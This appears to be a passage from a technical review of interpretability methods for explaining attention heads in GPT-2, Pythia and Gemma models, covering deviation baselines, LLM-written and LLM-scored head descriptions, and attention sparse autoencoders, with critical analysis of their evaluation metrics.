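$$z - \hat{z} = \underbrace{\sum_t (A_t - \hat{A}_t)\, v_t}_{\text{unusual routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \hat{A}_t\, (v_t - \mu_t)}_{\text{contextualised values}}$$

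Here $A_t$ is the actual attention to $t$, and $v_t$ is the vector that the head would move from $t$ in this text. The first part is large when the head attends to some tokens much more or much less than usual. The second is large when earlier layers have added so much context to the attended tokens that their vectors no longer resemble the average for those tokens. In the example, the extra 0.35 of attention to "as" belongs to the first part. If the vector for "as" carries information about the surrounding sentence that it normally lacks, the resulting difference belongs to the second.

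The baseline treats a text as an unordered collection of tokens, so shuffling the earlier tokens does not change its prediction. It also tracks only the 1,000 most common tokens, which cover about two thirds of positions, and gives all other tokens a single shared average.

### Testing the measure

If the deviation detects context-dependent behaviour, it should rise when a text begins to repeat itself, because induction heads then have something to copy. Adler and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 500 sequences, each a 128-token passage followed by an exact copy. The average deviation rose sharply where the copy began, and the model's loss fell at the same point. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so lower loss means better prediction.) The deviation rose most in head 5.1, a known induction head.

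The researchers also compared four kinds of prompt in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Induction prompts repeated part of a random sequence. Few-shot prompts gave several examples of a task, such as "hot: cold", and then a new word to complete. The other two kinds were ordinary web text and random tokens without repetition. For each kind, they shuffled the earlier tokens and measured how much the loss rose, to check how much the model relied on token order.

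| Prompts | GPT-2 small: deviation | GPT-2 small: rise in loss when shuffled | Gemma-2-2B: deviation | Gemma-2-2B: rise in loss when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.46 | 7.09 | 0.54 | 5.03 |
| Few-shot | 0.37 | 5.86 | 0.50 | 6.33 |
| Ordinary text | 0.29 | 2.53 | 0.47 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

For GPT-2 small, the deviation was the same for ordinary text as for random tokens, even though shuffling the ordinary text made the model's predictions much worse. Random text produces unusual routing simply because its token combinations are rare in the corpus used to compute the averages. Contextualised values contributed more to the deviation in ordinary text (0.11) than in random text (0.07). The deviation distinguishes broad conditions much better than particular sentences, and within each kind of prompt it was almost no help in identifying which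 prompts depended most on word order.

Adler and colleagues also replaced the output of every head with the baseline's prediction at positions holding one of the 1,000 common tokens. They did this in Pythia models of three sizes, saved at 19 stages of training. Through about the first 100 training steps, the replacement barely changed the loss, although the models had already learned a good deal by then. During those steps, the heads did almost nothing that depended on the order of the earlier words. The effect on the loss became larger shortly afterwards and kept growing through the period when induction heads form.

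### The least predictable heads in GPT-2 small

To rank the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output over all occurrences of each common token, then compared the result with the baseline's average prediction. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions in different texts, so a high score means that the head departs from the baseline in a consistent way.

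Three induction heads and five heads that copy names were among the top twenty. The induction heads, such as 5.5, deviated mainly through unusual routing, because the token they attend to depends on what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The name-copying heads, including 10.10, Vig and Belinkov's acronym head, deviated mainly through contextualised values.

Five of the top seven heads wrote information about position and had little to do with phrases. Three of them, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.7, attended most strongly to the first token at 90 per cent or more of positions. The share of attention on that token changed smoothly as the text went on, so their output varied with position even though the vector at the first token stayed the same. When Adler and colleagues removed the positional part of all five heads' outputs, the loss rose by 0.012, about 38 times as much as when they removed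 the same directions from other heads in layer 1. The rise was greatest when the next token was part of a number. So a head that looks dormant from its attention pattern may be useful because the amount of attention it gives to the first token varies.

Adler and colleagues tried to describe four other heads in the top twenty that had no established role. For each head, they searched 600,000 tokens for the eight places where its output deviated most from the baseline. They then took the part of the output that the baseline missed and estimated which vocabulary tokens it would promote, using an average of how vectors added at that layer affect the model's final scores.

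They concluded that head 5.2 moves an abstract sense of degree or limitation into the current position. They report that the missing part at "any" in "little, if any" decodes to "whatsoever" and "incidental". A passage about tickets at $1,000 a head decodes to "minimum" and "whopping", and "only then is B allowed" decodes to "nor" and "authorised". But the four tokens they list beside "little, if any" are "hin", "ailable", "afloat" and "incidental", so "whatsoever" was presumably further down the ranking. Other examples do not fit their conclusion. The full stop in "Susan G. Komen" decodes to "quartered", "illions", "ailable" and "duly", and a hyphen in the football formation "4-2-3-1" decodes to "anthem" and "pont". The decoding ranks all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, including many fragments and rare words, so a reader looking for words of degree near the top may find some by chance.

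Head 6.8 is closer to the "as early" example. Adler and colleagues associate it with idiomatic comparative frames. Three of its eight contexts contain an "as ... as" construction, such as "as quickly as I could", and in all three the head gives more than half of its attention to "as". A fourth is "to say the least". The other four include "two and a half hours", "Mighty No. 9" and the name "Donald John Trump". The main evidence for the description is where the head attends in about half of the examples, since the decoded tokens offer little support. For instance, "as quickly as I could" gives "dstg", "Berks" and "Nay".

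The evidence for head 9.8 is stronger. All eight of its examples decode to the subject of the document, such as basketball teams for a sports report, even in several where the head attended mostly to the first token. Adler and colleagues propose that head 8.3 responds to lists and repeated constructions. Merullo and colleagues had earlier described it as attending to a word that could plausibly come next. One of the new examples fits both descriptions: in "There will be good days with your boyfriend. There will be miraculous days", the head attends from the second "be" to the earlier "days".

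Adler and colleagues do not claim that these characterisations are complete or highly accurate. The ranking of heads comes from ordinary text, but each description is based on eight extreme examples, chosen by deviation instead of attention, so the descriptions are open to much the same doubts as those based on top examples.

### Predictable heads that still matter

Some heads at the bottom of the ranking have well-documented functions. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, are among the most predictable in GPT-2 small. Head 0.1, for example, scores 0.001, while the highest score for any head is 0.412. "Attend to copies of the current token" is a rule about pairs of tokens, so the averages in $W$ capture it completely. The baseline also sums attention over all copies of a token, so it cannot distinguish attention to an earlier copy from attention to the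 current token itself.

Heads that always attend to the previous token also score low, for a different reason. The baseline predicts their output badly in any single text, because its prediction does not depend on which token came before. But the score compares averages over many texts, so the individual errors cancel. For example, the average output and the average prediction at "of" both reflect the words that usually precede it.

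The order of averaging matters just as much for heads that act rarely. Head 15.0, the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B, ranks third of 208 heads when Adler and colleagues average before measuring the deviation, but 203rd when they measure the deviation at each position in ordinary text and then average. At most positions there is nothing to copy, so the head is inactive and the baseline predicts its output well.

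When a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as turning words into their opposites, function-vector heads write vectors at the end of the prompt that carry information about the task. Adding these vectors to a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task. Adler and colleagues looked for such heads in Gemma-2-2B by picking the ten whose output on a task's prompts differed most from the average for ordinary text. When they added the combined vector from the heads picked for each task, the model gave the right answer for 93 per cent of new words on past tenses and 76 per cent on opposites.

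Four of the heads picked for opposites, capital cities or past tenses are among the fifteen most predictable in the model over ordinary web text. One of the four, head 6.0, is a doubtful member because it qualified on the capital-city task, where the combined vector worked only 1 per cent of the time. The comparable heads in GPT-2 small also score low, but less so, ranking 19th and 26th from the bottom. These heads depart from their averages on prompts with worked examples, which are presumably too rare in web text to affect the score much.

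A head's behaviour is context-specific here if its output points in a different direction from the one predicted by the common tokens present and the head's average response to them. The deviation measures only direction, so a head that writes ten times as much as usual in the predicted direction has a deviation of zero. The deviation also does not show whether the unpredicted part of the output improves the model's predictions.

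The measure also treats some phrase-specific behaviour as ordinary. A head that attends to "keep" from "in" wherever the two occur together follows a fixed rule about a pair of tokens, so it should score low even though it helps to complete "keep in mind". The score at "early" should be higher for a head that attends to "as" in "as early" but ignores it in "as he left early", because the baseline cannot account for word order.

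## Descriptions written and scored by a language model

GPT-2 Large has 720 attention heads, too many for anyone to describe by reading examples, so Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 do most of the reading. They showed it texts in which a head was active and texts in which it was not, asked it to describe the difference, and tested whether the description predicted the head's activity on new texts. They wanted to explain why a head acts on one particular neuron in some texts but not in others, which is a narrower question than what the head does overall.

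### Choosing the neurons and the texts

The procedure begins with next-token neurons. For every MLP neuron, Neo and colleagues took the dot product of its output weights with the embedding $e_t$ of each token in the vocabulary and kept the largest:

$$s = \max_t \; w_{\text{out}} \cdot e_t$$

The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the later layers, so the study used the top 40 from each of the last five layers, considering only neurons whose token is a whole word. A dot product also grows with the length of the output weight vector, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron favours only one token. When a high-scoring neuron is strongly active, though, its token is typically the model's top prediction.

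The texts came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and academic writing. The researchers ran 10,000 of them through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly at any position. They then cut words from the beginning of each text as long as the neuron kept at least 80 per cent of its activation, and discarded any text still longer than 100 tokens. For example, they cut a news article about plans for a baseball stadium in Oakland to "while baseball stadiums can come and", where the next word is "go".

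Short texts are easier to compare, but the rule for cutting them depends on the neuron's activation, while the aim is to describe heads. When several heads contribute to the same neuron's activation, the cut can remove the words that one head relies on without lowering that activation by 20 per cent. The paper's pseudocode scores the heads on the shortened texts, so that head would count as inactive even if it had been active in the full article.

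### Which heads count as active

Neo and colleagues define a head's attribution score as its contribution to the neuron's activation. Heads in layers above the neuron score zero, since the neuron never receives their output. They count a head as active on a text when its score exceeds the mean score on that text by two standard deviations.

This threshold varies between texts. Suppose that on one text the scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the threshold is 0.9 and a head scoring 1.2 is active. On another text, a few other heads score much higher, which raises the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.7. The threshold is now 1.6, so the same head is inactive even if it still scores 1.2. A description of when this head is active would therefore partly describe when other heads have low scores.

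Neo and colleagues kept only heads that were active on between 25 and 75 per cent of a neuron's texts, so that there were always both active and inactive examples to compare. They gave GPT-4 both groups, typically 15 to 20 examples in total, and told it which word the head helped to predict. Each text ended with that word, although the head acts one position earlier.

Each description was tested on ten new texts that strongly activated the same neuron, taken from a separate part of the Pile. GPT-4 was given the description and one text at a time, without worked examples, and answered yes or no to whether the head would be active.

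### "As early as", "number" and "all the way"

For the "as" neuron, the active examples include "could begin as early as" and "The lead would reach as high as". The inactive ones include "a video game console such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". Both groups strongly activate the neuron, so "as" is a likely next word in every case, but this head contributes to only some of them.

The phrase "so long as" is the most informative of the four. It has an adjective just before the final "as", like the active examples, but it begins with "so", so an adjective in that position is not enough to activate the head. Neo and colleagues summarise the head's contexts by their form, "as ADJECTIVE as". GPT-4 describes their meaning, listing approximate times, possible ranges, and comparisons of speed or level. Both descriptions cover "as early as" and "as high as". The phrase "as funny as" fits the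 first description but probably not the second, because it doesn't express a time, range or speed. None of the printed examples is of that kind.

For the "number" neuron, the procedure found two heads. One is active when the context involves ranking, as in "number one", and the other when it involves identification, as in "mobile number" and "passport number". The identification description is easy to understand because "passport" is already in the text when the head acts. The ranking head also acts before "number" appears, so it cannot be responding to the "one" that follows. It must respond to something earlier that makes a ranking likely, perhaps a mention of a music chart, but the description doesn't identify what that is. The "day" neuron in GPT-2 Medium also has two such heads, one for "one day" in statements about the future and one for "present-day" and "modern-day".

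The most detailed example is a head for the "way" neuron. GPT-4 described the head as active when "all the way" indicates a complete path, a journey or an exhaustive explanation, and inactive in phrases like "put it this way". The paper prints eight test texts that GPT-4 classified correctly with this description. The head is active for three of them, including "stretches as far west as South Dakota", which continues to "all the way". It is inactive for the other five, including "it does not work that way" and "the commercial buildings give way".

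A much simpler rule, that the head is active if the two words before "way" are "all the", also classifies all eight texts correctly. The eight texts therefore give no reason to prefer the longer description. A sentence like "I'm with you all the way" might distinguish the two, because it contains the phrase but the path is only a metaphor. The head is not tied to a single token sequence, since one of the active texts has "ALL THE" in capitals, which GPT-2 represents with different tokens from "all the".

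### The explanation score

To measure how well a description predicted the head's activity, Neo and colleagues counted GPT-4's correct and incorrect answers. A true positive (TP) is an active text that GPT-4 called active, and a false positive (FP) is an inactive text that it called active. True negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN) are the corresponding counts for the answer "inactive". The printed formula is

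$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$$

The paper calls this the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but the two fractions in its formula are predictive values. They are the share of "active" answers that are right and the share of "inactive" answers that are right. The true positive rate is $TP/(TP+FN)$, the share of active texts that GPT-4 recognised, and the true negative rate is $TN/(TN+FP)$.

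Suppose seven of the ten texts are active. GPT-4 labels five of them active, misses the other two, and correctly labels the remaining three texts inactive. The formula gives $(5/5 + 3/5)/2 = 0.80$, while the average of the true positive and true negative rates is $(5/7 + 3/3)/2 \approx 0.86$.

The difference matters more for a description so vague that GPT-4 always answers "active". On the same ten texts, $TP$ is 7, $FP$ is 3, and the second fraction is zero divided by zero. Neo and colleagues then use the other fraction alone, so the description scores 0.70. With true rates it would score $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.50$, which suits a description that carries no information. The same description would score 0.30 for a head active on three of the ten texts. The score therefore depends partly on how often the head is active in the test set.

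The special rule for missing fractions suggests that the paper's wording is wrong, rather than its formula. The true rates are calculated by dividing by the numbers of active and inactive texts, and one of these is zero only if all ten texts belong to the same class. The researchers had already excluded those cases, so they would not have needed the rule if they had used true rates.

A test with only ten texts is also noisy. Guessing by coin toss gets at least eight of the ten right about 5.5 per cent of the time. Among 200 useless descriptions, around 11 would score that well by luck, so even a poor method can be expected to produce a few high scores.

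### How good the descriptions were

Neo and colleagues tried three sizes of example set for GPT-2 Large.

| Texts per neuron | Mean score | Skew of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.571 | +0.02 |
| 20 | 0.575 | −0.13 |
| 30 | 0.565 | −0.05 |

They chose 20, though the three means barely differ. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the average description is only slightly better than a guess. But the descriptions vary a good deal. Those like the one for "all the way" classify new texts well, and many others must be close to useless.

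The paper puts more weight on the skew, which measures a distribution's asymmetry. A negative skew means that most scores are bunched towards the upper end and the low ones are more spread out. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons from each of the last five layers and got a skew of +0.23, so next-token neurons do seem to give a different distribution from random ones. The paper also treats a negative skew in the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models as evidence that the descriptions beat chance, but this doesn't follow. The scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have a negative skew, yet their mean is exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

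GPT-4 failed in a consistent way on heads that were active when a text repeated a phrase. One such text contained "huge amounts of money to go there" twice, and another contained "How many minutes are there" twice. The correct description is that the text repeats an earlier phrase, which is when an induction head copies. GPT-4 instead wrote that the head was active in texts with "a more complex context or multiple ideas and events". In other cases it attributed the activity to the texts' length. The texts were often longer, but only because the shortening procedure had to keep the first copy of the phrase.

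Neo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 looks for words or meanings that the active texts share, but here each text repeats a different phrase. The 100-token limit probably removed many other examples of this behaviour, since the first copy of the phrase is often further back than that.

### Testing the heads by ablation

The researchers also set the output of individual heads to zero and measured how much the probability of the neuron's token fell. The probability fell more on texts where the head was active than on texts where the head was inactive. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, gave p-values of about $10^{-5}$ for GPT-2 Small, $4 \times 10^{-13}$ for Medium and $2 \times 10^{-23}$ for Large.

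Such small p-values mean the two distributions almost certainly differ, but with enough texts even a trivial difference will produce them. The changes in probability were small compared with the original values. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads may take over the missing head's role.

It is also unclear whether this test evaluates GPT-4's descriptions. The paper introduces it as a check on them, but its figure groups the texts by whether the head was "active", which elsewhere in the paper refers to the attribution score. If it means the same here, the result shows that a head that contributes strongly to the neuron's activation helps to predict the token. This supports the attribution score, but the result would be the same even if all of GPT-4's descriptions were wrong.

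### What one word can show

Comparing texts that all activate the same neuron prevents a description from succeeding by naming the next word, because that word is the same in the texts where the head is active and those where it is inactive. For example, "helps to predict *as*" does not distinguish "as early as" from "such as".

The description is limited to these texts. It doesn't cover what the head does at "early" in "she left early", or anywhere in a text where the "as" neuron is inactive. Neo and colleagues leave open whether one head works with several next-token neurons in this way, and they leave the neurons' weaker activations for later work. A phrase-level description from this procedure is best read as conditional. In this case, the head contributes in "as ADJECTIVE as" among texts that strongly activate the "as" neuron.

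They do offer a reason to expect the results to hold across kinds of text. For 50 pairs of neuron and head, they counted how many of the Pile's component datasets the neuron's texts came from, and it was always at least two and usually three to five. This is meant to answer the interpretability illusion, in which a description depends on the corpus. But the count includes both active and inactive texts, so a head could still be active only on texts from one dataset. In that case, the phrase's effect couldn't be separated from that of the dataset's other characteristics. One GPT-2 Small head for the word "then", for instance, is active in shell scripts, where "then" follows an "if" condition. The head might be responding to almost any of the many differences between code and prose.

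The attribution score also covers only the direct path from head to neuron, so it misses any influence a head has on the neuron by changing what later heads and MLPs do. The procedure also leaves out heads that reduce the neuron's activation. A head that suppressed "as" in the wrong contexts would have a strongly negative score, and the procedure would count it as inactive there.

Neo and colleagues conclude that heads use next-token neurons to predict words that have not yet appeared in the context. This fits "all the way" and "one day", but their leading example is less clear. In "as early as", the first "as" is already in the text, so a head that attends to it and copies it might also activate the "as" neuron. The inactive example, "so long as", has no earlier "as" to copy. Texts where "as" occurs earlier for an unrelated reason, such as "as a child he would play so long as", could help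 separate the two explanations.

### Phrase descriptions for heads in the first layer

The paper's appendix identifies each further example by three numbers. For a GPT-2 Small head described as active in "or so", they are 10, 2003 and 11. These are apparently the neuron's layer, its number within that layer, and the head's number in a list of all the model's heads. One entry has head number 0, so the list starts from zero. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so if the list goes through the model layer by layer, number 11 is the last head of layer 0, or head 0.11.

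The list could instead give the first head of every layer, then the second head of every layer, and so on. Head 11 would then be in layer 11, above the neuron in layer 10, so its attribution score would be zero by definition. Head 71 in Pythia-160M, paired with a neuron in layer 9, rules out this order for the same reason. In layer-by-layer order, four of the eight examples for the two smallest models are heads in layer 0, namely those for "or so" and "and so on" in GPT-2 Small, and for "little is known about" and "and so on" in Pythia-160M.

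A head in the first layer (layer 0), like any head in a one-layer model, takes only individual tokens and their positions as input. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this fact to split each first-layer attention pattern in GPT-2 Small into two parts. The first is how much the head would attend to each position if every token were the same, and the second adjusts this for particular tokens.

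This limits what the descriptions can mean. GPT-4 described head 0.11 as active in phrases that approximate a quantity, such as "Another 20,000 or so". At "or", the head can attend to "or" itself or to the tokens of the number, and it can write a vector that helps the "so" neuron. It cannot detect that the number and "or" belong to one expression. It should behave much the same in "The 20,000 visitors can come by bus or", where they do not, apart from the effects of distance and of other tokens competing for attention. The head's contribution is therefore closer to a skip-trigram than to recognising a phrase.

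"And so on" may have an even simpler explanation. The neuron predicts "on", and the head acts at "so". If the head wrote the same vector at every "so", that would be enough to separate "and so on" from "based on" and "rely on", without any information about lists. Checking the head's output at the end of "he told her to do so" would show whether the "and" matters.

Because the threshold moves, the head could also pass from active to inactive when its own output hardly changed from one "so" to the next, if heads in later layers, which do have access to context, changed their scores. The descriptions can still be useful as predictions, since "or so" may well be where head 0.11 stands out. But any understanding the model has of approximate quantities must come from other parts of the model.

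### Describing the signals between heads

A more recent pipeline describes smaller units than whole heads. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look for the reason why a head attends from one token to another in a given text. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the attention score between query position $i$ and key position $j$ is $x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j$, where $\Omega$ is the head's QK circuit written as one matrix. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, turns this into a sum over pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$:

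$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

A term is large when the query vector lies along $u_k$ and the key vector lies along the matching $v_k$. Each of these vectors is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so each term divides further into one piece per component. Franco and colleagues call a piece a signal if it matters for the head's attention. To decide which pieces matter, they rank them by their estimated effect on the attention weight and remove them, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens available, or 0.125 for a text of 20 tokens.

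They applied this to 100 sentences like the ones about Mary and John, in three models. To describe a signal, they searched 10,000 texts from the Pile, cut into spans of 32 tokens, for the pairs of tokens that matched its two directions most strongly. They marked both tokens in the top 40 spans and asked a version of DeepSeek-R1 for one short description. Gemma 3 27B then judged whether the marked tokens fitted the description in each of 20 of those top examples and 20 random ones.

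| Model | Signals | Median accuracy | Median precision | Median recall | Counted as interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 31% |

Precision is the share of accepted examples that are top examples, and recall is the share of top examples that the judge accepted. With a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.68, the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top examples but also about 8 of the 20 random ones. A description that fits 40 per cent of randomly chosen token pairs must be very broad.

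A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts its top examples more often than random ones by a statistically significant margin, after a correction for the number of signals tested. A signal with seventeen top examples and eight random ones accepted would usually meet this criterion, since the p-value is about 0.004. Franco and colleagues state that the criterion separates signal from noise but does not fully measure the quality of a description, and they call the descriptions suggestive but not conclusive.

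Another weakness of the set-up is that the 20 top examples in the test are the highest-scoring half of the 40 that the describing model worked from. A description that fits those particular texts by accident therefore has an advantage. Neo and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on new texts.

The describing model was told to answer that there was no valid interpretation unless it was more than 90 per cent certain, but it gave that answer for fewer than 1 per cent of signals in each model. For Gemma-2 2B, 69 per cent of signals then failed to qualify as interpretable. Language models tend to supply whatever kind of description the prompt requests. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page shows another example, from a tool that OpenAI wrote to describe heads by pairs of tokens. One description reads "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'". The entry's label suggests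 that it describes a feature of the residual stream in Gemma 2B, and such a feature does not attend to anything.

The signals can distinguish different causes of the same behaviour in a head, which a single description of the head cannot do. In GPT-2 Small, head 9.9 copies the name of the person who receives the object. When that name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head attends to "Kelly" because of a signal described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. When the name comes first, the head relies instead on more general signals about repeated structure. Removing signals also reduced the model's performance on the task more than removing random ones did, which supports the signals themselves. Only the judge supports the wording of the descriptions, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the descriptions for these illustrated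 cases outside the scored pipeline.

### Why random examples are easy to reject

The median accuracy of 0.70 for signals can't be meaningfully compared with the mean score of 0.575 for heads, because the tests are too different. They differ mainly in their negative examples, the texts on which the component is supposed to be inactive.

A hypothetical head is active before "as" only in "as ADJECTIVE as". One description of it is correct, and the other is only that "as" comes next. The random test uses 20 top examples and 20 random positions, and in this example none of the random positions comes before "as". The same-word test uses five active and five inactive texts, and "as" comes next in all ten.

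| Description | Correct with random negatives | Correct with same-word negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "as" comes next | 100% | 50% |
| "as ADJECTIVE as" | 100% | 100% |

Random negatives cannot show whether "second item" or "numbered items" is the better description of a signal. The signal that supposedly marks the second item in a pair has top examples such as "IRS-1 and IRS-2" and lists of variables like "a1, a2, a3". Random text differs from these in nearly every respect, including subject, grammar and vocabulary, and any description that captures one of these differences will score well. "Numbered items" would therefore do about as well as "second item". Testing the word "second" requires examples in which the marked token is the first item.

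Friedman and colleagues face the same problem with features of head outputs in GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they compare the 100 texts that activate it most with 100 random texts that don't activate it at all. This leaves out every text with a weak or moderate activation, where a rule is most likely to go wrong.

Same-word negatives are also limited, because they never test the head on unrelated text. If the imagined head were also active throughout computer code, the description "as ADJECTIVE as" would still score 100 per cent in the second column. Random negatives could reveal that activity if the researchers measured the head on them instead of assuming it was inactive.

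### Earlier evidence from neurons

Researchers knew about the problem with random examples before anyone applied these methods to heads. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how closely GPT-4, using only the description, could reproduce the neuron's activations on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

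Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explained in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* why a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5 per cent. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to one of the two years it lists.

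The researchers therefore looked for errors deliberately. They took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6 per cent. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large corpus for strings that did activate the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

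The neuron responded to 64 per cent of the strings that its description covered, and the description covered 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neuron. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

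Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. If a neuron represents years, giving it the value it has for "2000" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They did this with groups of neurons chosen either by GPT-4's descriptions or at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had no more effect than the random ones, and number neurons were the only exception. Choosing neurons by how well their activations matched the relevant words worked much better than either method.

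Some of the trouble comes from the ambiguity of ordinary language. One description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". GPT-4's description of the "as" head is also ambiguous, because "a comparison with a certain level" might or might not include "as funny as". A judge has to decide such cases, so the score depends on the judge's interpretation as well as on the description.

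These figures come from GPT-2 XL neurons and 2023 describers, so they do not give an error rate for heads. But the same test could easily be applied to heads. For the "as" head, it would involve two steps that Neo and colleagues did not take: writing 20 new "as ADJECTIVE as" phrases to see how often the head is active, then searching ordinary text for everything else that activates it.

Few others have worked on describing heads. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey work that attaches written descriptions to parts of language models. Their table of methods has about ten entries for sparse autoencoder features and two for attention heads: the work of Neo and colleagues, and a method that compares a head's weights with a list of predefined relations. They describe Neo and colleagues' work as finding heads that copy earlier tokens, but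 its stated conclusion concerns words that have not appeared before. They also list its score under correlation with simulated activations, but the score counts yes-or-no answers.

Feldhus and Kopf argue that most automatic evaluation scores are still correlational. When a second language model acts as the judge, a high score may reflect its skill at finding patterns instead of the quality of the description. They recommend more tests that intervene on the model, and a shared benchmark of components with agreed descriptions so that researchers can compare their methods.

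## Sorting a head's output into features

When a head has several functions, researchers can split its output into parts and describe each one. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. A feature is a direction in activation space that is inactive on most inputs and that people can often interpret. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers and used them to label all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

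### Training on all the heads at once

A head's weighted sum of value vectors, $z$, has 64 numbers in GPT-2 small before the head multiplies it by $W_O$. Kissane and colleagues joined the $z$ vectors of all twelve heads in a layer end to end, which gave 768 numbers at each position. They trained one SAE per layer to rebuild this longer vector:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

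Here $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the feature's activation, which is never negative. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Most of the SAEs had 24,576 features, but on average only 3 to 21 features were active at once, depending on the layer.

A separate SAE for each head could not find a feature that several heads write together. The researchers worked with $z$ instead of the layer's final output because the model adds the heads' contributions together after multiplying by $W_O$, which makes it much harder to see which head contributed what.

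To measure what the SAEs missed, the researchers replaced each layer's attention output, one layer at a time, with the SAE's version. A score of 100 per cent means the model's predictions lost no accuracy, and 0 per cent means they were as poor as with the layer's attention output set to zero. The twelve layers scored between 76 and 99 per cent. Two of the researchers also examined 30 random features per layer, excluding those that almost never activate. They found a clear pattern in 80 per cent on average, ranging from 60 per cent in layer 8 to 97 per cent in three of the early layers. Because the samples are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41 to 77 per cent.

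### Tracing a feature to a head and a token

The 768 numbers in a feature's direction consist of twelve slices of 64, one for each head. Kissane and colleagues use the length of each slice to estimate how strongly that head writes the feature. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice for head $k$, the head's share of feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The shares sum to one, so if all twelve heads write a feature equally, each has a share of 0.083. Head 7.9 has a share of 0.49 in the feature most closely tied to it. If the other eleven heads divided the rest equally, each would have less than 0.05.

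This is a rough measure. It uses the weights alone, so it does not depend on how much each head contributes when the feature is active in real text. For that, the researchers use direct feature attribution, which works because an active feature's activation is a simple sum (constants aside):

$$f_i = \sum_k \sum_j a^{(k)}_j \left( w_{i,k} \cdot v^{(k)}_j \right)$$

Here $a^{(k)}_j$ is the attention that head $k$ gives to token $j$, $v^{(k)}_j$ is the head's value vector at that token, and $w_{i,k}$ is the slice of the SAE's input weights for feature $i$ and head $k$. Each term belongs to one head and one earlier token. Summing over tokens gives a head's contribution to the feature, and summing over heads gives a token's contribution.

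One feature in layer 9 of GPT-2 small helps predict "half" after phrases like "two and a". *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda, 2024) reports this as a surprise, because recognising the phrase seems to require combining two conditions, a number and the word "and", and the researchers expected an MLP to do that. Suppose, for illustration, that a single head writes this feature at "a".

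| Earlier token | Attention | Match between value vector and feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "two" | 0.30 | 8.0 | 2.40 |
| "and" | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The head gives most of its attention to the first token, but about 94 per cent of the feature's activation comes from "two". The calculation takes the attention weights as given, so it does not show why the head attends to "two". Friedman and colleagues address that question by extracting rules from such features. A head in layer 9 may not need to combine the two conditions by itself, because earlier layers may already have added information about "and a" to its query.

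### Do the features fit their descriptions?

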